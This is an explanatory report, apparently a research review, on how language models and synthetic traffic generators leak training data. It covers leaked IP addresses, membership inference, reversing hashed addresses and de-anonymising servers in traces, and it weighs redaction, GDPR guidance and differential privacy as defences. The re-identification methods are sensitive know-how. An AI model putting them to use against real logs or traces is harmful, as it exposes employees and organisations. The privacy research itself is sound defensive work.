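| NetDiffusion | Image model | One pixel per bit | Headers of up to 1,024 packets, without IP addresses |
| NetShare | Generative adversarial network | Columns of a table | Addresses, ports and selected header fields |

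Only TrafficLLM is a language model in the usual sense. NetSSM is similar because it also learns by predicting the next token, but it keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens instead of accessing each one again. NetDiffusion turns packets into images and fine-tunes an image generator on them. NetShare trains one neural network to produce records that a second neural network can't distinguish from real ones.

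The five datasets covered smart devices, online services such as streaming and video calls, and attacks. Each contained 480 to 1,103 captures and roughly one to two million packets. To make the test hard for the attacker, Tran and colleagues trained every generator except NetDiffusion for only one pass. They prompted TrafficLLM and NetSSM with only the name of a traffic type, and generated 30 outputs for each.

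### Addresses in the output

The researchers scored leaked addresses in two ways:

coverage = real addresses the model generated / all addresses in the training data

confidence = real addresses the model generated / all addresses the model generated

If the training data contains 2,000 addresses and a model generates 875 different ones, 700 of which are in the training data, its coverage is 35% (700 of 2,000) and its confidence is 80% (700 of 875). For source IP addresses, confidence exceeded 80% on four of the five datasets, and NetSSM leaked the most. Coverage exceeded 35% on some datasets. Each dataset contained thousands of addresses, so a model could expose hundreds or more.

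As with the threat reports, luck can explain only a few common addresses. Many of the others probably belong to public services, whose replies also carry a source address. A Netflix address is public, but leaking it reveals that someone on the network used Netflix.

At 80% confidence, the attacker also has a much easier job than with email, where only one in 13 of GPT-J's address-like strings matched the Enron list.

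### Does a ten-token match count as a leak?

Tran and colleagues also looked for copied sequences, counting an output as extracted if it contained at least ten consecutive tokens that appeared verbatim in the training data. For both TrafficLLM and NetSSM, at least 40% of outputs met this test on four of the five datasets, and more than 80% did on some.

Ten tokens is a low threshold. In NetSSM, ten tokens are ten bytes, less than two MAC addresses. If each token is a hexadecimal digit, they are only five bytes. Some of those bytes may be protocol boilerplate. For instance, the same four bytes follow the MAC addresses in nearly every IPv4 packet.

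The study's results suggest that boilerplate alone explains few of the matches. When the researchers replaced the addresses in NetSSM's training data and kept the other header fields unchanged, extraction fell to zero. Matches made up entirely of boilerplate should have remained after that change. The matches also clustered in the parts of the header that hold MAC and IP addresses. But a model could reach a high extraction rate by repeating the network's most common pair of MAC addresses, so the rates don't show that it copied whole packets.

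NetDiffusion's extraction rate was zero, which is hard to reconcile with the stated rule. Its tokens are bits, and ten bits have only 1,024 possible patterns, so almost any output should match something in the training data. This result is therefore weak evidence that NetDiffusion is safe.

### Why busy servers are the most exposed

Addresses that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data were much more likely to leak than rarer ones. Repetition has the same effect in email and logs, but traffic contains far more of it. In a capture of 400,000 packets, a server involved in 5% of the packets appears 20,000 times in a single training pass.

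The busiest machines, such as file servers, login servers and routers, are often the ones an intruder most wants to find. To test whether a model would reveal how they connect, Tran and colleagues mapped the 100 pairs of addresses that exchanged the most data, drawing a dot for each address and a line for each pair. They did this for both the real and the generated traffic, then compared the two maps.

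NetSSM's output reproduced up to 40% of the addresses and 35% of the links on the map of communication between IP addresses. It reproduced every address and link on the MAC address map in some cases. NetShare reproduced very little of either map. The reproduced addresses mostly belonged to hubs, machines that communicate with many others.

Complete recovery of a MAC map may be less serious than it sounds. MAC addresses identify devices only on the local network, so all traffic from the internet carries the local router's address. A small laboratory network may contain only a handful of MAC addresses and even fewer connections, so its map is easy to memorise, and a large office network would be a harder test.

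### Settings that identify software

Header fields can also reveal a machine's operating system. Chu, MacMillan and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data* that the "ttl" field alone could separate Windows machines from Mac and Ubuntu machines in one public dataset.

Tran and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of such fields in each generator's output and in real traffic, where zero means identical. NetSSM came closest on most fields, with distances of 0.10 for "ttl", compared with 0.32 for NetShare, and 0.05 for the amount of data in a flow.

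A short distance is hard to interpret as a privacy measure, because a good generator should match these distributions. The study didn't compare the output with held-out captures from the same network, so it can't separate memorised records from general patterns. The patterns can also be sensitive if they reveal to outsiders which systems a company uses.

### What the membership tests measured

In the membership tests, the best attack identified 88% of training captures at a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUC was at least 80% on four of the five datasets. NetSSM was the most vulnerable model, followed by TrafficLLM. The attack on NetDiffusion was much less effective. To attack TrafficLLM and NetSSM, the attacker needed only the probabilities that each model assigned to a capture's first packet.

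But these figures may be weak evidence about individual captures. For each dataset, the researchers set aside two types of traffic as non-members. They split the captures of every other type in half, trained the generator on one half and gave the attacker the other half as examples of members, although the generator had never trained on that half. The attack therefore learned to recognise which types of traffic the generator had trained on. It could succeed by distinguishing video calls from malware, without detecting whether the generator had trained on a particular call.

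This can still expose a secret, such as whether a company's staff use a certain application. The low false-positive rate is also less precise than it looks, because the researchers kept at most 60 captures of each type. That left at most 120 non-members, so a 1% rate allows at most one false alarm.

Chu and colleagues avoided the main problem by drawing members and non-members at random from the same type of traffic. They trained each generator on 2,500 short captures of ten packets each. Their attacker could read the model's internal scores and had practised on ten similar models trained for the purpose. The attack identified 90% to 98% of NetSSM's training captures and wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of the others. This is strong evidence that NetSSM retains details of individual captures, at least against an attacker who has the weights and similar traffic to practise on.

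NetShare was vulnerable too. The attack on NetDiffusion did no better than guessing, but Chu and colleagues call that result inconclusive. By the end of training, NetDiffusion's loss was about 32% higher on new video-call captures than on its training captures. Yeom and colleagues showed that a gap like that gives an advantage to an attacker who compares losses. The attack on NetDiffusion used the model's predictions instead of its loss, so a different attack might succeed.

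### More passes and more data

Training TrafficLLM and NetSSM for ten passes instead of one made them copy more sequences and generate a higher proportion of real addresses. The same change made NetShare reproduce a larger share of its training addresses.

Doubling the training data had less consistent effects. NetSSM copied more sequences, while TrafficLLM copied about as many as before. Results for addresses varied between datasets, probably because extra captures add both more copies of busy addresses and more variety.

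Training on more data also made membership inference against NetSSM considerably more successful, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned language models on text. The design of the membership test could explain the difference. A generator trained on twice as many video calls should model all video calls better, including those it has never seen, and this general improvement raises the attack's success rate.

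### Anonymised addresses and added noise

Tran and colleagues tested five changes to NetSSM's training data. Three altered the addresses, by replacing them all with a single constant, giving each a consistent random substitute, or setting the end of each to zero, so that 10.20.4.17 became 10.20.4.0. The other two added random noise to sensitive header fields such as "ttl" and packet size, at different strengths set by ε, where a smaller ε means more noise.

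The table shows how each measure changed compared with unprotected training. A negative number means better privacy in the first three columns of results and a less useful output in the last two:

| Change to the training data | Membership | Extraction | Header properties | Fidelity | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Captures with many flows** | | | | | |
| One constant | −0.03 | −0.43 | +0.02 | −0.15 | not tested |
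| Consistent substitutes | −0.18 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.14 | not tested |
| Shortened addresses | +0.02 | −0.43 | +0.03 | −0.06 | not tested |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.03 | not tested |
| Noise, ε = 1 | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 | not tested |
| **Captures with one flow** | | | | | |
| One constant | −0.38 | −0.91 | +0.11 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Consistent substitutes | −0.14 | −0.91 | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
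| Shortened addresses | −0.23 | −0.91 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Noise, ε = 1 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

All three ways of changing addresses cut extraction to zero, which is unsurprising because the model no longer trained on the originals. They didn't reduce the leakage of header properties, and they had mixed effects on membership inference. Noise reduced property leakage but left extraction largely unchanged, since the researchers added it to header settings and not to addresses. They tested each change separately, so it is unclear how well noise and substitute addresses would work together.

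Replacing each address with a consistent substitute also preserves the network's structure. The busiest server is still the busiest under its new address, which can help in attacks on anonymised traces.

The loss of accuracy may be smaller than it appears. Tran and colleagues trained classifiers on the synthetic traffic to recognise devices or online services, then tested them on real captures from the same datasets. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning which address belongs to which device, but this wouldn't help on another network. In the dataset that Chu and colleagues used to recognise operating systems, for example, all the Mac traffic came from a single address. *ANT* (2026), a benchmark for recognising what AI agents do from their traffic, masks source and destination addresses to prevent this shortcut. For many classification tasks, a company could therefore remove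 the addresses to help accuracy as well as privacy.

Some generators need no captured traffic. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) describes language models that produced synthetic traffic from protocol rules and statistical constraints, without fine-tuning on raw traffic. Attack detectors trained only on this synthetic traffic reached an F1 score of up to 0.956. This approach prevents a model from memorising a company's packets, but constraints based on the company's own statistics could still reveal something about its network.

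### Recognising a user without addresses

Removing addresses doesn't hide how a person or server behaves. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell from synthetic traffic that a particular user or server had contributed to the training data. Their attack, TraceBleed, uses only packet sizes and the time between packets.

The attacker needs other traffic from the same source. For example, a café could record a customer's browsing and later look for that customer in synthetic traffic released by their internet provider. TraceBleed cuts the recorded traffic into overlapping periods and trains a model to give similar embeddings to periods from the same source. It then checks whether any synthetic traffic has an embedding close to the target's.

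On real traffic with the addresses hidden, TraceBleed's F1 score was 81% higher than random guessing's. It also beat guessing on much of the synthetic traffic. In an internet backbone dataset and a data centre dataset, 78% of the generator settings tested leaked information about sources. The share was 11% to 33% in the other three datasets, two of which used simulated users.

RTF-Tab, which is based on GPT-2 and produces traffic packet by packet, was one of the most exposed generators. Jin and colleagues write that it leaked in every dataset, but elsewhere in the paper they say it protected the users in one of the simulated datasets.

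The attack does not reliably show whether any one person's traffic was in the training data. When TraceBleed identified a source as present, it was right about 58% of the time on average, compared with 38% for guessing. It also missed many sources that were present. Each dataset had only 45 to 217 sources, and an attacker searching among thousands of users would probably make many more false identifications.

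Two of the generators, NetShare and *NetDPSyn* (2024), offer differential privacy for single flows or packets, but a user who creates thousands of flows can still leave a recognisable pattern across them.

Releasing more synthetic traffic can also increase leakage. When Jin and colleagues increased the amount from the size of the original dataset to ten times that size, TraceBleed's F1 score rose by 59% on average. Tran and colleagues found that doubling the output did not expose a larger share of addresses, but TraceBleed needs enough traffic from each source to recognise its behaviour. A company that wants to share synthetic traffic should therefore release a limited amount and keep the generator private, because anyone with the generator can produce as much as they like.

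Jin and colleagues also built a defence, TracePatch. Before releasing synthetic traffic, the company runs TraceBleed on it and slightly changes the packet sizes and timing of traffic from the sources it recognises, while keeping the overall statistics similar. On NetShare's output, this made the attack less accurate than guessing and reduced fidelity by 9%. The protection was weaker for larger releases. For RTF-Tab, TracePatch reduced the attack's F1 score by 12% when the synthetic dataset was as large as the original, but by only 0.6% when it was ten times as large.

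## How much protection do redaction and pseudonymisation give?

A company can remove identifiers from its records before training so that the model cannot memorise them. Redaction deletes or masks each identifier. Pseudonymisation replaces it with a consistent substitute, which someone with a key or lookup table can link back to the original. With either method, people and machines can still be identified if the software misses an identifier or if the rest of the record reveals who or what it describes.

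### Seven ways to treat one address

The backup server's log line contains the source address 203.0.113.58. The table shows what seven techniques would do to it, using invented substitutes and hash values:

| Technique | Result | What survives | Who can recover the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | src= | nothing | nobody, from this field |
| Type label | src=[IP_ADDRESS] | the fact that there was an address | nobody, from this field |
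| Random substitute from a table | src=198.18.44.7 | which events share an address | anyone with the table |
| Unkeyed hash | src=9f2c61d0 | which events share an address | anyone |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | src=51be07aa | which events share an address | anyone with the key |
| Prefix-preserving encryption (Crypto-PAn) | src=91.140.22.201 | which events share an address, and which addresses share a network | anyone with the key, and partly anyone who identifies a neighbouring address |
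| Truncation | src=203.0.113.0 | the network | nobody exactly, but only 256 candidates remain |

A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, and nobody can easily run it backwards. With an IPv4 address, nobody needs to. There are only 2³² possible addresses, so an attacker can hash them all and look for a match:

4,294,967,296 addresses / 1,000,000,000 hashes per second ≈ 4.3 seconds

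An attacker can also use the results to reverse every other hashed address in the dataset. Hashing all of the roughly 281 trillion possible MAC addresses would take just over three days at the same speed. The first half of a MAC address usually identifies the manufacturer, so an attacker who guesses the manufacturer code has only 16.8 million possibilities left to try. Hashed usernames are even easier to reverse for anyone with a staff list.

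HMAC mixes a secret key into the hash, so an attacker without the key can't compute hashes to compare with those in the records. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* describes keyed codes as stronger than simple hashes for this reason. Anyone who steals the key can run the four-second search, so the company should store it separately from the records and the training system. Destroying the key helps only if the original logs are gone too, because otherwise someone could match them to the pseudonymised logs by timestamp.

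Crypto-PAn encrypts addresses one bit at a time:

new bit i = old bit i XOR f(key, old bits 1 to i − 1)

XOR flips the old bit if the keyed function f returns 1 and leaves it unchanged if f returns 0. Two addresses that begin with the same bits therefore still have the same number of leading bits in common after encryption, so an analyst can see which machines are on the same network.

The drawback is that identifying one address partly reveals its neighbours. Suppose 203.0.113.77 is encrypted as 91.140.22.150, and an attacker has worked out that 91.140.22.201 stands for 203.0.113.58. The two encrypted addresses share their first 25 bits and differ in the 26th, so the same must be true of the originals. The attacker therefore knows the first 26 of the 32 bits in 203.0.113.77, which leaves 64 candidates.

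The company should delete the password in the same log line rather than replace it with any of the substitutes. Even a keyed hash would reveal which accounts share a password, and a model rarely needs that information.

### What a consistent substitute reveals

Security analysts often need to know whether two events involve the same account. For example, an account that fails to log in to 40 servers within a minute is probably under an attacker's control. Analysts can still see this pattern if a consistent label such as USER_7c21 replaces the account's username, but not if every username becomes [USER].

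The same label also links all of an employee's logged events. If USER_7c21 logs in at 8:55 each weekday, often opens the personnel database and has no activity for two weeks in August, a colleague who remembers Hanna Bakker's holiday could work out that the label is hers. The colleague would then know that every other event with that label is hers. Changing the key each month would limit this, but it would also make slow attacks harder to spot.

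Pseudonymisation reduced the exposure of identifiers in Kapelinski and Kreutz's vulnerability scans, but they didn't test whether a model had learned the behaviour associated with a label.

### Identifying servers in anonymised traffic

In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2007), Coull, Wright and colleagues used servers' behaviour to identify them in anonymised network traces, which are recordings of packets or connections. Each address was replaced with the same substitute throughout, and packet contents were removed. The researchers used only the traces and public information.

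They first picked out the busiest addresses and built a profile of each. An address that sends most of its traffic from port 80, for example, is probably a web server. They then measured how evenly its connections were spread over its visitors:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log n

Here n is the number of different visitors and p is each visitor's share of the connections. A value near 1 means the connections are spread evenly, as on a popular public website, and a value near 0 means a few visitors make most of them.

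Coull and colleagues tried to identify the best-known web servers in a 24-hour trace from a department at Johns Hopkins University. They ranked the department's web servers by how often each name appeared in the first pages of a search engine's results, and the top three had 30, 11 and 9 mentions. They matched these names, in order, to the web servers with the highest entropy in the trace, and all three matches were correct. In total, they identified three of the seven busy web servers and two of the three busy mail servers.

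The researchers identified 66% to 100% of the busy mail servers and 28.6% to 50% of the busy web servers across all the networks they studied. These percentages come from small numbers of servers, and the researchers couldn't check their answers for one network.

That network belonged to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had removed its routers' own traffic before publishing the traces. The routers' substitute MAC addresses still appeared in other packets, so Coull and colleagues could work out where the routers were. They also found 31 subnets (sections of the network) and got the size of only one wrong. Publishing connection summaries without MAC addresses would have prevented this mapping, but the servers would still have been identifiable.

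These attacks used the traces themselves, not a model trained on them. But a traffic generator could pass on the same patterns, since NetSSM reproduced many of the links between a network's busiest machines. Ordinary employees' computers are less exposed to this particular attack because they have no public reputation to match.

### How well scrubbing works on text

In email and other free text, a program has to find the identifiers before it can remove them. This automatic redaction is often called scrubbing. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard experiment on how much scrubbing helps.

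The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights, on three datasets: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and online reviews of doctors and other health services. They compared ordinary training, scrubbing, differential privacy at ε = 8, and scrubbing combined with differential privacy. The scrubber used two existing programs to find 21 types of identifier, and replaced each identifier with [MASK].

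The attackers could read the probability of every possible next token. Lukas and colleagues tested three attacks:

- In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the records. The researchers generated 15,000 passages from an empty prompt and collected the identifiers in them.
- In reconstruction, the attacker has a scrubbed sentence and tries to fill a gap. The attack generates 64 continuations of the text before the gap, inserts the names it finds in them, and keeps the one that makes the whole sentence most probable.
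- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer.

The researchers excluded identifiers that the original GPT-2 could already produce or predict. These are the results for the 774-million-weight model trained on court cases:

| | No protection | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: training identifiers recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
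| Extraction: generated identifiers that were in the training data | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct answers | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference: correct answers from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 96% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| Perplexity on new text (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

The zeros reported for scrubbing overstate its protection, because Lukas and colleagues used the same programs to scrub the training data and to count the leaks. If the programs missed a name, it stayed in the training data, and if the model later produced it, the programs would probably miss it again. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their figures as a lower bound on leakage. The experiment is good evidence that a model doesn't leak identifiers that the scrubber removed, but it doesn't measure how many the scrubber missed.

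Scrubbing also did little to hide which documents were in the training data, since membership inference still had an AUC of 82%. Differential privacy reduced the AUC to chance, but a few identifiers still leaked. Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy protects the person who contributed a record, but the same fact about a person may appear in many people's records. Even in models trained with differential privacy, an identifier's risk of leaking depended on how often it was repeated.

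The scrubbed model's perplexity is probably higher partly because the identifiers themselves are lost. When the researchers masked identifiers only in the unprotected model's output, its perplexity rose from 9 to 14, compared with 16 for the scrubbed model.

Extraction recovered 7% of the identifiers in the Enron emails from the unprotected model of the same size. Reconstruction found the right name 12.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for an older attack that ignored the text after the gap. With differential privacy, reconstruction succeeded 0.55% of the time.

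### What detectors miss

Lukas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector found 97% of names in medical records but only 80% of care-unit numbers. In another test, detectors found 84% to 93% of identifiers after training on labelled examples of the same kind of text, and 77% without that training. At 77%, a dataset with 10,000 identifiers would contain 2,300 of them after scrubbing.

Repetition makes a complete removal unlikely. If a detector catches 97% of the mentions of a name, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 mentions survives is

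1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

A detail that survives in one place is much less likely to be memorised than one that appears 50 times, so the scrubbing would still have helped. In logs, however, a detector's misses are rarely independent. If it fails to recognise "--pass Tulip-7719" once, it will probably miss every night's copy of that line.

Detectors trained on ordinary prose rely partly on the words around a name, and a log line has few of them. "h.bakker" doesn't look the way a name would in a sentence, and the password could be mistaken for a product code. The address 203.0.113.58 might also appear as cb00713a in hexadecimal, or inside a hostname such as ip-203-0-113-58.isp.example. Presidio, one of the programs Lukas and colleagues used, had similar trouble with port numbers and altered email addresses in the threat reports.

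In structured logs, a company can find much of the sensitive data by field, because its engineers know that an address follows "src=" and a password follows "--pass". They can then search the remaining free text for every name in the staff directory and every machine in the inventory. These searches still won't find details such as an employee's hospital visit, and Lukas and colleagues note that no public detector recognises a description of someone's appearance.

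### Training that never predicts identifiers

A company can leave identifiers in the training text but never train the model to predict them. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, tested this on BERT-type models, which learn by predicting hidden words. They fine-tuned the models on hospital discharge summaries and never hid direct identifiers, such as names, or indirect identifiers, which they defined as words that appeared in only one patient's records. The models could still use these words to predict the words around them.

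About 60% of the distinct words appeared in only one patient's records, but these words made up less than 3% of the text, so removing them left the model with almost as much to learn from. The rule also catches misspelled names, which ordinary detectors tend to miss.

After 16 passes of ordinary training, the largest model, RoBERTa Large, could predict about 8% of the identifiers at least once. Replacing direct identifiers with "X" reduced this to just under 6%, and the new method reduced it to about 1%. Models trained with the new method also classified patients by smoking status and obesity-related illness as well as ordinarily trained models did. Differential privacy at ε = 8 kept the share of identifiers predicted to about 2%, but made the models much worse at predicting words.

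The researchers then tried to identify which patients' records were in the training data, by counting how many of each patient's indirect identifiers the model predicted. The table shows the share they identified at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Model | Ordinary training | Direct identifiers replaced | Identifiers never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million weights) | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
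| DistilRoBERTa (66 million) | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large (340 million) | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

Replacing names and other direct identifiers did not consistently protect the data, and the attack on BERT became more successful. The new method protected the data far better, but the attack looked only for the words that the method avoids predicting. An attack based on the model's loss over a whole record might find more. Boutet and colleagues also point out that the method has no formal guarantee and that their dataset was small.

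Leaving the identifiers' tokens out of the loss could extend the same idea to models that generate text. This would need testing, because the threat-report models produced IP addresses even though their fine-tuning loss covered only the answers. The one-person rule would also need changes for company records. hr-db01 may appear in every administrator's logs, and Hanna's phone number appears in the mailbox of everyone who replied to her, so neither would count as an indirect identifier under the current rule.

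### When pseudonymised data is still personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issues guidance on the difference.

According to the EDPB's (2025) summary of guidelines on pseudonymisation, linking pseudonymised data back to a person requires extra information, such as a lookup table or secret key. A company that replaces usernames with keyed hashes and keeps the key can still identify its employees, so its logs remain personal data.

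Pseudonymised data may or may not be personal data for a recipient without the key. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). It depends on whether the recipient has means of identifying people that it is reasonably likely to use.

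The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, applies this ruling. A contractor that processes records on a company's behalf must treat them as the company would. A firm hired to fine-tune a model on pseudonymised logs therefore handles personal data even if it never receives the key. An independent recipient can rely on its own position, but a contract that forbids re-identification is not enough by itself.

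The draft also rules out pseudonyms that someone can easily reverse, which would include unkeyed hashes of IP addresses. A pseudonym can identify a person without revealing their name if it lets an organisation distinguish them from others and treat them differently. A security team arguably does this when it investigates USER_7c21.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the company or anyone else, including people who were not meant to have the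 model.

The EDPB expects regulators to assess each model case by case. They may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. They should look at how the company chose and cleaned its data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against attacks including membership inference, model inversion and the extraction of training text. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. If the company's documentation doesn't allow a regulator to confirm that the protections work, the regulator can find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

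A low average leakage rate won't meet this standard if one employee's phone number is easy to extract. Boutet and colleagues, who include a legal scholar, argue that protecting the fine-tuning data can't make a model anonymous if the original model already retains personal data from pretraining. On that view, a company that starts from an ordinary public model would fail the standard even if it redacted its own records perfectly.

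The 2026 draft adds a practical check that compares the model with a version trained without a given person's records. If both reveal the same information about that person, the answer doesn't count against the model. Researchers use this comparison to separate memorisation from guessing.

Anonymity under the GDPR depends on whether people can be identified, so it doesn't cover every secret in a security log. A legally anonymous model could still reveal the password of a machine's account, such as svc_backup.

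### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, and the EDPB's anonymisation guidelines were still a draft. In late 2026, a company therefore had to work with the existing definition, the *SRB* ruling and Opinion 28/2024.

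## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any record, whatever the record contains, whereas redaction protects only the values that a person or program recognises as sensitive. How much differential privacy protects a record depends on a number called ε and on what the company counts as one record.

### The definition

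Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Ignoring δ, adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. This also limits what an attacker can learn about whether the record was in the training data. If the attacker starts by giving that a probability p, the model can raise it to at most

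e^ε × p / (e^ε × p + 1 − p)

| ε | e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7% | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real attack may achieve much less.

The δ term allows the limit to fail in rare cases. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of n would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so δ has to be much smaller than 1/n. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a δ this small as the usual practice.

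The same paper explains two useful properties of the definition. Post-processing means that nothing people do with a private model can weaken the guarantee unless they use the private data again. Composition means that the privacy losses add up each time they reuse the data. A company that trains a new model on the same emails every month, each time with ε = 2, reaches a total ε of 24 after a year by simple addition, although more careful accounting gives a lower figure.

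The guarantee doesn't cover facts that the model would have learned from other records anyway, such as the format of the company's email addresses.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD changes ordinary training in the following way:

1. The training program forms each batch at random, including every record independently with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch, whereas ordinary training needs only their average.
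3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a length C if it is longer than that. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5 and stays the same.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every number in the total. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
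5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
6. Accounting software calculates the total ε for a chosen δ from σ, the sampling probability and the number of updates.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains. A log line with a surprising password tends to produce a large gradient, so clipping often affects it more than it affects a routine line.

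The noise makes learning harder, but a larger batch reduces its effect. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise on each number in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, for a batch of 64, and only 0.00024 for a batch of 4,096. Larger batches also use each record more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee somewhat, so the privacy accounting has to include the batch size.

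The total length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. For a batch of 64, it is about 16 with a million trained weights and about 490 with a billion, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Private training is slow because the noise is so much larger than the gradient, although the noise partly cancels out over many updates because it points in a new random direction each time.

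### What counts as one record

In most studies of differentially private language models, the guarantee covers one text sequence at a time. But a single break-in can fill hundreds of log lines, and one employee can appear in thousands of emails. A guarantee for each line or email gives much weaker protection to a person or organisation that appears in many of them.

To see how much weaker, imagine removing k related records one after another. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by a factor of e^(kε). The group's ε is therefore kε, and its δ grows even faster:

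δ for the group = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 2 and δ = 0.00000001 for each record, this gives:

| Related records | ε for the group | A 1% suspicion can rise to | δ for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% | 0.00000001 |
| 2 | 4 | 36% | 0.00000008 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 20 | nearly 100% | 0.76 |

A δ of 0.76 makes the guarantee almost meaningless. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's vulnerability scans, each planted identifier appeared in ten records, and DP-SGD added no significant reduction in measured exposure. By this formula, even their stricter setting of ε = 2 gave the identifiers almost no formal protection. Tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD, but protecting hundreds of related lines still requires much more noise than protecting one.

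In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how to protect all of a person's records together. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Enron emails with LoRA and treated each sender's records as one unit. The median sender had two records in the training data and the busiest had 5,049, so protecting each record separately would have protected these senders very unequally.

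Researchers have compared two methods of giving each sender differential privacy. One keeps at most k records from each sender, then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to protect any group of k records. The other samples senders instead of records at each training step. It picks several pieces of text from each sampled sender, averages that sender's gradients, clips the average and adds noise. Clipping puts the same limit on every sender's influence on an update, however many records they have.

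Sampling senders worked slightly better, but both methods reduced the model's quality considerably. Without noise, the model trained by sampling senders had a perplexity of 18.6 on new emails. The best private result was 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1, so most of the loss in quality was already present at the weaker level of protection. Chua and colleagues also examined an algorithm that should in theory need less noise when different users' gradients are very similar, but the gradients in their data were about ten times too far apart.

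According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), protecting single examples can give a more accurate model when users contribute few examples each or computing power is limited. That may suit a collection of unrelated support tickets, but not an archive of employees' mail.

Protecting each sender doesn't protect a person's details in other people's emails, a gap that Lukas and colleagues described. For logs, the protected unit could be a machine, an employee, an incident or a whole organisation. An incident-response team that trains on its customers' scans should probably protect whole organisations, because each customer's network is sensitive. But with only 40 customers, each update would average at most 40 clipped contributions, and the noise could easily hide the patterns they share.

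### Pretraining with differential privacy

VaultGemma, Google's privately pretrained model, shows what strong protection costs at a large scale. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on 2,048 chips, with batches of about 518,000 sequences and 100,000 updates. Even so, it performed much worse than an ordinary model of the same size, and roughly as well as GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

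| Benchmark score | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In return, the researchers detected no memorisation when they ran a 50-token continuation test on about a million training samples, even when they allowed small differences from the original text. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised some text. The formal guarantee also covers short passwords, which such a test would miss.

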